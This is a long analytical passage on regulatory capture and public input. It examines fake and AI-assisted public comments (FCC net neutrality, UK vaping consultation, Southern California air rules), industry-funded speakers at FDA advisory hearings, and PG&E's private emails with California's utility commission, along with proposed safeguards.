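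The current administration went further on 9 April 2025, when President Trump issued a memorandum directing agencies to use the good-cause exception to public comment to repeal regulations they considered unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. His reasoning, quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation, was that keeping a plainly unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest. The journal contrasts this with court rulings that the exception is for cases where delay would do real harm. The White House's regulatory office later told agencies that "direct repeal" was appropriate for plainly unlawful rules. Even the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, objected in *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules*, calling the exception a shortcut for only the rarest circumstances.

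Hart-Curran and Kranz describe several attempts to widen the other exceptions:

- In March 2025 the health department dropped a policy, in force since 1971, of inviting comments on rules about grants and benefits even though the law did not require it.
- In December 2025 the Justice Department removed rules against practices with discriminatory effects in federally funded programmes. It took no comments before or after, on the ground that the rules concerned grants.
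- In February 2026 it changed how immigration appeals work, calling this a matter of procedure and foreign affairs. A federal court rejected both claims and struck down much of the rule, and the government has appealed.

They also cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31% of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025. Without a comparable figure for earlier years, the count doesn't show how much the practice has grown.

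In these examples, the pressure came from the president and his appointees, so none of them shows a firm capturing an agency, but firms may still benefit. When an agency skips the comment period, firms can still meet officials privately, while most other people lose the stage at which they would first learn of a rule. Many of the new rules take effect immediately, so a company can gain a later compliance deadline before any court decides whether the agency should have consulted the public.

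## The US net neutrality docket: fake public comments paid for by industry

Even when an agency invites comments, some may be filed under the names of people who never wrote to it. The largest known example comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms. The FCC's *Restoring Internet Freedom* (May 2017) proposed to undo rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. Supporters said these "net neutrality" rules kept the internet open, while the broadband industry said they discouraged investment.

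The FCC received about 22 million comments and voted for repeal that December. In May 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published an investigation that found nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

### Where the fake comments came from

About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign run through Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups. The coalition paid $4.2 million for them, or roughly 50 cents each, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). A student on the other side of the debate, with no industry backing, submitted another 7.7 million. Investigators could not trace the source of 1.6 million more.

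The coalition wanted a large number of comments. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* quotes the investigation's finding that coalition members hoped public support would give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. One broadband executive, a former FCC chairman, told colleagues in an email that Pai should be able to talk about how many comments backed his position.

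To get those numbers, the coalition used intermediaries. According to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*, some non-profit groups set up pages where people could comment, but these collected few comments. The coalition's lobbying firm then turned to lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. Most of the comments were supposed to come from people signing up for a reward, such as a gift card or a discounted children's film, who would see a request to join the campaign next to the offer. Nearly every lead generator made up the responses instead.

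BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* reports that Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small Californian advertising firm that BuzzFeed News identifies as LCX Digital. LCX claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a stolen database posted online in 2016. It took most of the rest from a list it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding. Other fabricated comments in the docket included one in the name of a New York man who had died seven years before.

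### What the companies knew, and who paid

James found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, so she did not find that they had broken New York law. But she said that their conduct raised serious concerns, and that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Her report did not name the companies, although The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) notes that the coalition's website listed AT&T and Comcast as members.

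Only the lead generators paid penalties. In 2021, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media agreed to pay a combined $4.4 million and to change how they run campaigns. LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay another $615,000 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Lead ID, which had fabricated responses for 1.5 million people, paid $30,000, or two cents per person. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine to Companies* (2023) called the second round of penalties a slap on the wrist, which seems fair. The same firms had worked on many other campaigns. LCX alone fabricated the responses behind about 900,000 comments to the EPA and the federal agency for offshore energy.

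A long chain of contractors benefits the client even if nobody designed it for that purpose. Each company can say it relied on the next one's assurances, and the client gets its comments without learning how the contractors obtained them.

The affair still does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The industry clearly set out to influence the regulator, but the FCC's majority had proposed the repeal before the comment campaign could have persuaded it.

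### How the FCC used the comments

Several senators had asked FCC chairman Pai to delay the vote because of the suspicious comments. He refused, and gave his reasons in letters to them (2018): the commission did not decide by tallying comments, had never checked commenters' identities, and had not relied on comments that simply stated support or opposition. When people complained that someone had used their name, the FCC left the false comment in place and invited them to add a statement to the public record.

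Pai's account is plausible for the legal decision, since the final order ran to nearly 200 pages and dealt mainly with legal and policy arguments. However, Vice reported that the order cited no consumer comments, and that most of the organisations able to make the kind of argument the FCC would consider were telecoms companies. The FCC protected its decision from the fake comments by setting aside everything that looked like mere opinion, but this also excluded most of what ordinary people had sent.

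### What a comment count can and cannot show

People on both sides counted the comments anyway and got conflicting results. A study that Broadband for America commissioned put support for repeal at 69.9% after removing comments it considered fake or unverifiable, according to a Morning Consult opinion article, *Bots Lose, Real Americans Win With the Internet Policy Debate*. The coalition was making its case with a count of comments from a docket that its own contractors had filled with forgeries. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* cites an analysis that treated only about 800,000 comments as likely to be unique and authentic. By some estimates, more than 99% of those opposed repeal.

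Weiss also gives totals of about 17 million comments for repeal and 5 million against. These totals can't be right if, as James later found, a single student submitted 7.7 million against. Even careful researchers can miscount when they have to infer a comment's origin from its wording.

The second estimate is probably closer to the views of people who wrote their own comments, but it isn't a measure of public opinion either. As with public meetings, the result depends on who takes part, and that would be true even of a docket with 22 million genuine comments.

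A sudden rise in individually written comments can still alert officials to a concern they had overlooked. If hundreds of people in different towns report the same fault, their number is evidence that the fault is widespread, but officials need to know that the reports are real and independent of one another.

For most other purposes, agencies are right to weigh reasons instead of votes. US law invites people to submit "data, views, or arguments", so one engineer who finds an error in a safety calculation should count for more than a million people who endorse the calculation. The legislature has also told the agency what to consider, and a tally of the people who chose to comment cannot replace those instructions. But this approach favours people who can produce good evidence, and the EPA's air pollution rules show that those people often work for the industry.

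### From copied sentences to AI

Many of the 2017 fakes were easy to recognise afterwards because software had produced them by swapping synonyms. Weiss gives the example of a sentence with eight parts, each with three possible wordings, which yields 6,561 versions. Anyone who finds the pattern can identify every version.

In October 2019 Weiss tested whether a language model could avoid leaving such a pattern. He trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on past comments and had a program submit the results to a federal website. The site was taking comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. Over four days the program submitted 1,001 comments, more than half of the 1,810 the site received. Weiss then asked 108 people, after some training, to pick out the machine-written comments. They were right 49.6%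 of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. He withdrew the comments afterwards.

That experiment used GPT-2. Anyone can now get more fluent text from a free chatbot, so officials can no longer expect to identify fake comments by reading them.

Regulators also shouldn't treat every AI-written comment as fake. A resident who understands a proposal, asks a chatbot to put an objection into clear English and sends it under their own name has commented in good faith. Regulators should mainly check whether the named person agreed to the message.

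### Campaigns reported in 2025 and 2026

This distinction matters in the best-known recent case. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted 7–5 against two rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract a handful of comments.

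The Los Angeles Times, in *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had taken credit for the campaign. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign.

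The district's staff were also suspicious. Several messages from one CiviClick address appeared to come from different people, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Another message thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

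These replies are good evidence that some of the emails were unauthorised, but very weak evidence of how many. Even if the five people were typical, three denials out of five would be consistent with a true share from about 15% to 95%. The district called the check inconclusive. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that people might have forgotten, and denied that AI had written the letters in this campaign. An opinion article in the same newspaper, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), nevertheless described the whole batch as fake, which no one has verified.

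It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times they almost certainly did, and Klink has said they made "a massive difference", though he has a commercial reason to think so. An earlier version of the newspaper's story, which Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, mentions other pressures. About 250 people joined the board meeting to give their views, many of them worried about cost, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge. Klink also said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. The vote was 7–5, so any of these pressures could have decided it.

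Similar complaints have come from elsewhere:

- In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten residents said they had not sent emails against air quality rules that carried their names. A group organised by a local business association had used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI.
- In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails in favour of a gas pipeline, only to learn that the supposed senders knew nothing about them. CiviClick had produced the emails.

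In March 2026 California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). In all three places, named people have denied sending messages, but nobody has publicly shown that AI wrote them.

The British government has a much better count of the fake responses to its 2023 consultation on tobacco and vaping. Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026), which summarises research by academics at Edinburgh and Bath, reports that the health department identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent and excluded them. All but two of those chose the same answer opposing restrictions on disposable vapes, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported restrictions.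 If officials had counted every response, support would have appeared to be below 20%.

The researchers could not establish who was responsible. A simple script can tick the same box 90,000 times, though press reports blamed "AI bots". The department caught these responses because many came in quick succession from a few internet addresses and repeated the same wording, which a more careful campaign could avoid.

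### Checking identities

The lightest check tests only whether a person is submitting the comment. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easier for people than for software, might have stopped Weiss's program. It takes most people a few seconds, but it can shut out some people with disabilities, and capable AI systems may get past it. It would also do little to stop a contractor from filing comments in bulk, which Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, allows organisers to do.

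Requiring people to prove who they are would be more effective against impersonation. The firms that fabricated comments in 2017 had names and addresses, but they would have struggled to produce identity documents for millions of people. But many genuine commenters would give up, and some have good reason to stay anonymous. An employee who wants to report a danger at a regulated firm may not trust the agency to keep their name secret. Identity checks also would not have exposed Kyushu Electric's planted questioners, who were real people with a hidden interest.

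A confirmation email is a reasonable compromise. The agency emails the address on each comment and marks the comment as confirmed once the person clicks a link. This adds a step for genuine commenters, and some will miss the email, so the agency should still read unconfirmed comments for any facts they contain. A forger could supply email addresses it controls, but creating thousands of convincing ones takes more work than copying a list. The South Coast district has considered a secure portal for comments, which could include this step.

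### Disclosing who paid

An agency could require anyone who organises a mass campaign to name its original funder and every contractor, and to keep proof that each person agreed to take part. The rule would have to cover the original funder because Broadband for America worked partly through other non-profit groups. A stricter version would make the funder liable for forged consent even if it didn't know about the forgery. That would have given the broadband companies a strong reason in 2017 to check what their contractors were doing.

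People who write for themselves would have nothing to fill in if the rule covered only large campaigns. Small charities would face more paperwork, and some might stop organising campaigns, which would make their supporters less likely to comment. Donors to unpopular causes may also fear retaliation, and a rule that exposed them could face a constitutional challenge in the United States.

Asking people to declare their own interests is cheaper but relies on honesty. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks the UK parliament, 307 respondents to the vaping consultation disclosed links with the tobacco industry. Officials could take those links into account when they read the replies. Whoever sent the 90,835 automated responses is unlikely to have declared their interests. Speakers at public hearings may also not mention that a company has paid for their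 travel.

### The 2021 federal recommendation

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed these problems a month after James published her findings. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) keeps the three categories in its title separate. Ten thousand people who knowingly sign the same letter have done nothing wrong, whereas one comment in a stranger's name may be a crime. The main proposals are:

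- Agencies should use software to group identical or nearly identical comments.
- They should label comments that they know a computer generated, or store them separately.
- They should let people ask for the removal of comments that falsely carry their names, even after the deadline.
- If they rely on a computer-generated or falsely attributed comment in a final rule, they should say so.

These are sensible administrative measures that require little effort from genuine commenters. But when software groups similar comments, officials can miss the one letter to which somebody has added a useful fact. If the agency publishes only one example from each group, people may also be unable to check that their own comments arrived, a problem the Administrative Conference recognises. The labelling proposal is less workable now, because agencies usually can't tell whether a computer wrote a comment,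 and a label could discredit someone who only wanted help with their English. The removal proposal works only if victims find out that someone has used their name. The Conference also takes no position on how much weight an agency should give to the number of comments on each side.

### Samples drawn by the regulator

A regulator can draw a random sample of comments and ask the named senders whether they wrote them. The South Coast district tried something like this, but only 3% of the people it contacted replied. If the people who replied were typical, about 150 replies would be enough to estimate the share of forgeries to within eight percentage points. At a 3% reply rate, the district would have had to contact about 5,000 people to get that many. Telephone calls and letters might get more replies than emails, and so might asking within days of the comment's arrival, while people still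 remember it. Genuine commenters would have to put up with an unexpected call from a government office. The regulator should never treat silence as proof of forgery, or it will discard genuine comments from people who were too busy to reply.

Officials who want to know what the public thinks would do better to survey a random sample of the population than to rely on the docket. A well-run survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and no contractor can add names to it. Many respondents will not have thought about the subject before, so their answers may depend on how the questions are worded. Citizen panels try to solve this problem by giving members time to learn. With a survey, commenters would have less influence through sheer numbers, but they could still give the agency facts and arguments it doesn't have, as the law invites them to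 do.

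## US drug approval hearings: speakers funded by drug companies

At US drug approval hearings, the company seeking approval may have paid for a speaker's trip or may fund the group the speaker represents. Most speakers probably believe what they say, and they give their own testimony, whereas the fake comments on net neutrality carried the names of people who had not written them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies can sell in the United States. It has more than 30 advisory committees of outside experts, which it can consult in public when a decision is difficult.

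### How a committee meeting works

The FDA appoints most committee members for terms of up to four years, and can add temporary members who know the relevant disease. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) looks closely at the two committees that review opioid painkillers. Each is meant to have 11 core voting members, including a consumer representative, and may also have a non-voting industry representative.

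Committee members with a financial interest in the outcome generally cannot take part unless the FDA grants a waiver. The FDA relies on members to disclose their own interests. For 17 opioid meetings between June 2018 and May 2025, it sent 496 invitations, which led to 15 recusals and one waiver. In 2019 it withdrew its guidance on how it judges members' financial conflicts, and by March 2026 it had not published a replacement, although a 2012 law requires one.

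At a typical meeting, according to MedTech Dive, the company presents its data, FDA reviewers present their own analysis, and committee members ask questions and later vote. The open public hearing usually falls between the presentations and the committee's final discussion, so its speakers are often the last outsiders the members hear.

Under guidance from the FDA (2013), this hearing lasts at least an hour unless the speakers finish sooner. Each speaker usually gets five to ten minutes, and the FDA can hold a lottery if too many people apply. The company whose drug is under review can't use this session. The chair encourages speakers to disclose financial interests, such as a company's payment for their travel, but tells them they can speak without doing so. Members may then question a speaker about the testimony, but they are not supposed to ask further about financial relationships. This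 protects sick people from hostile questioning, but it also leaves members unable to find out how a speaker came to be there.

At the 17 opioid meetings, 28 of the 137 public presentations included no disclosure statement. Most speakers who made one said they had no relevant interests, but a few said the company had paid for their travel or asked them to speak.

The committee's vote does not bind the FDA, but the FDA usually agrees with it. Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings* (2025) cites researcher Joseph Daval's finding that the FDA's action matched the committee's recommendation 262 out of 298 times from 2010 to 2021. The committees may not have caused this agreement, since they and the FDA study the same trials.

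### Speakers' ties and what they recommend

Matthew Abola and Vinay Prasad published a study of these speakers in 2016, and Prasad said the industry had "hijacked that microphone". They analysed 28 of the 49 meetings that the FDA's cancer drug committee held from 2009 to 2014, according to TechNewsLit (2016). Medical Xpress' *Uncovering the financial ties of advocates for cancer drug approval* (2016) reports that 95 of the 103 public speakers supported approval and only six opposed it.

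The detailed figures appear in a systematic review by Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues (2019), *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*. Of the 31 speakers who disclosed financial ties to the company, 11 had only received travel money, 18 only represented an organisation that the company funded, and two had both ties. Abola and Prasad found two more speakers who did not disclose that their organisations had taken the company's money.

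None of the eight speakers who did not support approval reported a tie. If ties were unrelated to opinions, this would happen only about one time in 20, so the pattern suggests a connection. But 64 of the 95 supporters also reported no tie, so company money can't explain most of the support.

A 2018 study by McCoy and colleagues covered 112 appearances by patients and advocates before one of the painkiller committees. Speakers disclosed ties in 22 of these, and online searches found six more where the company had funded the speaker's organisation before the meeting. The odds of supporting approval were about six times as high for speakers who disclosed a tie as for those who did not. The sample was small, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to almost 29.

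In a much larger study published in 2025, Leah Rand and colleagues analysed 1,481 testimonies at 161 meetings on drug approvals from 2015 to 2023, according to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings*. They found that 82% of speakers supported approval and 43% disclosed a conflict of interest. Speakers with a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug, a much smaller difference than McCoy and colleagues found.

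Personal experience with the drug made more difference to speakers' positions than funding did. Among patients who had taken the drug and their relatives, 99% supported approval. Many of them had used it in a clinical trial, and people who did badly on a drug are less likely to travel to a hearing about it. Public health advocates from organisations not tied to a particular disease, such as Public Citizen, were the only group that mostly opposed approval, with 72% of their testimonies against it.

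### Whether testimony changes votes

None of these studies shows that a public speaker changed a committee's vote. Rand's team did not design theirs to test this, and Rand told the Harvard Gazette that committees and the FDA consider too much other evidence for researchers to isolate the effect. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, Hayes and Prasad (2018) acknowledge that they have no data showing that financial ties change what public speakers think, but they think it is reasonable to assume so because the evidence on doctors points that way. In the largest study they cite, committee members with financial ties to a company were 1.49 times as likely to vote for its drug as members without ties.

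The FDA could test the hearing's effect fairly easily by asking committee members for a private, provisional vote just before it and comparing this with their final vote. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because some members might stick to their first answer to be consistent. Rand's team has been interviewing committee members about how they use patients' testimony, which should help, though people are not always good judges of what persuaded them.

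### Patient groups that take company money

A speaker who has personally received no industry money may still represent an organisation that depends on it. Khabsa and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of patient and consumer organisations. In the studies that used questionnaires, a median of 62% of organisations reported industry funding. Among groups known to receive such funding, a median of 29% acknowledged it on their websites.

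The American Pain Foundation got 90% of its 2010 funding from drug and device companies. Investigative journalists found that it published guides playing down the risks of opioids and backed the industry in court. It closed in 2012, after a US Senate committee asked about its links with opioid makers. In Quebec, a cancer coalition persuaded the health minister to pay for three lung cancer drugs despite official advice against it. The coalition had received money from 13 drug companies, including the makers of all three drugs. Its records show that it persistently lobbied insurers to cover cancer drugs, but they show no attempt to get manufacturers to lower their prices.

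In one survey that Hayes and Prasad cite, only 7.7% of patient groups said they had felt pressure to adopt their donors' positions. But a company can influence a hearing without pressuring anyone, by funding groups that already want faster approvals and giving nothing to those that want better evidence. The hearing can then favour the company even if every speaker is sincere.

The FDA usually seats one patient representative and one consumer representative at each advisory committee meeting, and some of them are active in advocacy groups funded by drug companies. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took drug company money that year. At about 11% of the meetings,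 the money came from the company whose drug was under review. Representatives often did not mention these affiliations at the meeting.

To be useful, a disclosure of an industry tie has to name the company, because the tie may not favour the company seeking approval. Khabsa and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Graham and colleagues, which found 61 conflicts of interest among patient and consumer representatives from 2009 to 2012. Only seven involved the maker of the drug under discussion, while the other 54 involved competitors of some kind.

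### The flibanserin meeting of 2015

Flibanserin is a daily pill for premenopausal women who are distressed by a lack of sexual desire. The FDA refused to approve it in 2010, after an advisory committee voted against it, and again in 2013. In the trials, women taking the drug reported about 0.5 to 1 more satisfying sexual events a month than women taking a placebo. The drug could also cause low blood pressure and fainting, especially with alcohol.

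In 2014 a campaign called Even the Score began accusing the FDA of sexism. Its backers included women's health groups and Sprout Pharmaceuticals, the small company that then owned flibanserin. The campaign claimed that the FDA had approved 26 drugs for men's sexual problems and none for women's. Critics replied that the count included many versions of the same few ingredients, and that none of those drugs treated low desire in men. But the campaign shifted the debate from one drug's risks and benefits to whether the FDA took women seriously. In terms of the independence checklist, it was trying to set the hearing's question in advance.

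Two advisory committees met jointly on 4 June 2015. At the open public hearing, women described what the condition had done to their relationships and asked for a treatment. The campaign had paid for some of them to travel there. Other speakers, including the National Women's Health Network, opposed approval. The committees voted 18–6 in favour, on condition that the FDA did more than put a warning on the label. The FDA approved the drug that August with a prominent warning about alcohol, and required prescribers and pharmacies to obtain certification. Two days later another company, Valeant, agreed to buy Sprout for about $1 billion.

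Hayes and Prasad cite the campaign as an example of companies using patients and advocacy groups to win approval for drugs with marginal benefits. The campaign may have helped win approval, but the sequence of events does not prove it, because the FDA received another large trial and more safety studies between the two committee votes. Some committee members may also have thought that women could decide for themselves whether a small benefit was worth the risk. The campaign more clearly succeeded in drawing attention to the drug, since members of Congress also took up its cause.

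### Why patients accept the money

Rand points out that most patients can't afford a weekday trip to the FDA's headquarters in suburban Maryland, so a company flies them in. In her study, 44% of patients and relatives disclosed a conflict of interest, and for most of them the conflict was company-paid travel. A plane ticket is a much weaker reason to praise a drug than a consulting contract, and patients with a fatal disease have far stronger reasons of their own to want a new treatment.

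The bigger problem is that the company decides whom to fly in. Even if free travel never changed anyone's mind, a company could choose the patients who had done best on its drug. Disclosing who paid doesn't give the committee the testimony of patients whom nobody invited. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Open Public Hearing Changes Urged* reports that at an FDA listening session, patient groups wanted more time for patients' experiences, while consumer groups and academics wanted more transparency about speakers' finances and a chance for people harmed by a drug to be heard.

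A public travel fund would stop the company from choosing who speaks while still letting patients take part, much as California pays some participants in its utility cases. Hayes and Prasad go further and suggest that patients in the main clinical trials record video diaries, with the committee watching a random selection. This would work better than an open invitation because a trial has a list of everyone who took the drug, including those who stopped because of side effects. The FDA would need to select the videos itself, since the company usually runs the trial. Live speakers could still add anything the videos had missed.

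### The fees that companies pay the FDA

Drug companies also pay the FDA directly. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the agency charge them for reviewing applications, as well as annual fees for approved products. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. These fees and similar ones for other medicines cover roughly two-thirds of what the FDA spends regulating human drugs.

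Companies pay the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so it does not buy a favourable decision. Reviews were slow before 1992, and the fees paid for more staff, which also benefited patients waiting for treatments. The dependence comes from the renewals every five years, when FDA officials negotiate with industry trade associations over the fees and what the agency will do in return, including how quickly it reviews applications. One current goal is to decide 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review. If Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would lose much of its drug review budget.

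The public has a smaller part in these talks. The FDA must hold a public meeting before they start, consult patient and consumer groups every month while they continue, and publish minutes of its sessions with the industry. It must also take public comments on the resulting package before sending it to Congress. The EPA does not have to be this open before it proposes an air pollution rule. But patient and consumer groups still meet with the FDA separately and comment on a package that the FDA and the industry negotiated. The current terms expire in September 2027.

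### Fewer meetings and new panels in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving on advisory committees wherever the law allowed. Its new commissioner, Marty Makary, said the scientific evaluation of products should be independent. The change was limited because a 1997 law requires most of these seats and their occupants already had no vote, according to pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees*. The FDA also promised patients and caregivers a bigger role, but patient representatives, unlike company employees, do vote, and Kanter and Mankowitz later showed that they often have links to company-funded groups.

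The committees then met less often. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites the investment bank Jefferies, which counted seven meetings in 2025, down from an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. The FDA went against three of the seven votes, or 43%, up from 16% between 2020 and 2024, but seven votes are too few to establish a trend. The three decisions did not all favour companies, since the FDA approved two drugs its advisers had voted against and rejected one they had supported.

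No committee met to discuss a drug between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* says that Makary and Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, had greatly curtailed the meetings. Prasad co-wrote the 2016 study of cancer drug speakers. Fewer meetings meant fewer company-funded speakers, but also deprived Public Citizen and other critics of a place to object on the record, while the companies could still talk to FDA reviewers about their applications.

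In 2025 the FDA also held five "expert panels". According to GAO, the agency does not consider them subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires agencies to ensure that advisory committees' advice is independent and transparent. Medical experts criticised two of the panels, on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause, as one-sided. Rand described ad hoc committees with apparent "intellectual conflicts of interest" on the administration's favoured topics. A doctor who has campaigned for a treatment for years may have no company money to declare, but a panel made up mostly of such doctors will not judge the treatment fairly.

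Formal committees can have the same problem, because the agency chooses their members. FDA regulations let the health secretary or the commissioner appoint members without the usual public call for nominations. Makary and Prasad left in 2026 and the meetings resumed, but many seats were empty. Shortly before two meetings in late July, the committee on cell and gene therapies had only four standing members. The FDA had until two days before each meeting to name the other members, which left outsiders almost no time to check their backgrounds.

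That month another committee narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids), despite little evidence that they were safe or worked. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, called the vote a victory for the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The week before, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Although the vote does not prove that anyone packed the committee, a ban on industry employees would not have stopped an official from doing so, because the agency would still have chosen all the other members.

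On 30 September 2026 the FDA (2026) began a nationwide effort to recruit a wider range of committee members. More applicants would give it a better choice, but the same officials would still choose the members. If the FDA published the full list of members several weeks before a meeting, with its reasons for choosing each one, outsiders would at least have time to object to a lopsided panel.

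## California's utility regulator: private contacts and paid public representatives

California pays for lawyers and expert witnesses to argue for customers in utility cases, which is far more support than a travel fund for patients would provide. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the state's privately owned electricity, gas, water and telephone companies. The governor appoints its five commissioners with the state senate's approval.

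### How the commission sets rates

A large utility has to justify its spending plans in a general rate case before it can charge customers for them. CPUC's *How Parties Participate in and Inform the General Rate Case Process* (2026) describes a procedure that resembles a trial. The utility files an application and other parties file protests. After a conference to discuss which issues the case should cover, the parties submit expert testimony, cross-examine each other's witnesses and file briefs. An administrative law judge, who works for the commission, then drafts a proposed decision. The parties comment on it, and the commissioners vote.

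Anyone can ask to become a party by showing an interest in the case and explaining what they would add, but few customers could do the work alone. In 1997 the commission called the issues "complex, highly technical and often obscure", as quoted by Clean Coalition (2018), a renewable energy group. Customers can also speak at public hearings, but a short speech can't replace an expert's check of the utility's forecasts.

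The cost of taking part in a rate case would put off even a customer with the right expertise. A recent proposal from Southern California Gas would add about $6 a month, or $72 a year, to bills, according to a KNX News report excerpted by TURN (The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group). In one earlier rate case, the commission paid a customer group $784,000 for its work. This is the collective-action problem that Stigler described, because no household would spend that much to save $72 a year, although millions of households together would gain from it.

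### PG&E's private messages

A trial-like procedure also depends on each side hearing what the other tells the judge. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the state's largest utility, bypassed this procedure through private contacts with the regulator.

In September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. The commission had to decide how much to fine the company and, in a separate rate case, how much customers should pay for safer pipelines. Emails released in July 2014 at San Bruno's request showed the commission's president, Michael Peevey, and his staff consulting PG&E on matters including the size of the fine, according to the Washington Examiner's *PG&E officials removed for improper communications*.

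More emails, from January 2014, concerned the choice of judge for the rate case. Brian Cherry, PG&E's vice president for regulatory relations, and Carol Brown, Peevey's chief of staff, discussed which commissioner would take the case (Cherry and Brown, 2014). A few days later, Cherry complained to Brown about the judge. She replied at first, "We don't control judge assignments" (Brown and Cherry, 2014). Cherry wrote that he wasn't sure the company could get anyone worse and that a very important case was in jeopardy. Brown then offered to see if anything could be done. The commission's chief judge eventually gave the case to the judge PG&E preferred, according to *Shakeup at PG&E, State Agency over ‘Inappropriate’ Talks*, a news report reposted by the Consumer Federation of California.

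PG&E disclosed about 20 of these emails in September 2014 and fired Cherry and two other executives. Peevey asked Brown to resign, withdrew from the San Bruno case and did not seek another term as commissioner. In November the commission fined PG&E $1.05 million. The vote was 3–0 because Peevey and another commissioner, Mike Florio, did not take part. Both had been personally involved in the emails about judges, according to the Los Angeles Times article *PG&E fined $1 million for improper emails to state utility regulators* (2014).

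PG&E's lawyers said that such contacts were rare and that commissioners shared the blame, according to Washington Examiner's *California utility faces penalty in judge-shopping*. They had a point about the blame, since the commission president's office had answered the messages for which the commission was punishing PG&E. Their claim that the contacts were rare was less convincing. A wider investigation ended in April 2018 with a settlement worth $97.5 million. PG&E gave up $73.5 million in revenue from customers and paid most of the rest to the state and two cities. It could not recover the fines through its rates, according to KTVU's *PG&E to pay $97.5M in penalty over deadly blast*. By then PG&E had disclosed more emails, and CPUC opened a second phase of the case to examine them.

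The affair meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. PG&E acted deliberately and got the judge it wanted, but the emails don't show that customers paid more as a result. In 2015 the commission also fined PG&E $1.6 billion over the explosion, more than the $1.4 billion its judges had proposed. Since the emails were public by then, the fine is weak evidence of what the commission would have done if the emails had stayed secret.

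### The 2016 reform

Private contact with commissioners was illegal in enforcement cases and unrestricted in rulemaking. Strumwasser and Palmer (2015), in *Report to the California Public Utilities Commission Regarding Ex Parte Communications*, described the rules for rate cases as complicated. According to Utility Dive, an executive could meet a commissioner alone in a rate case if the company told the other parties in advance. Strumwasser and Palmer's law firm, which had reviewed the rules for the commission, recommended banning these meetings. Behles and Weissman (2015), in *Ex Parte Requirements at the California Public Utility Commission*, told the state senate that the commission's rules were an outlier among comparable agencies.

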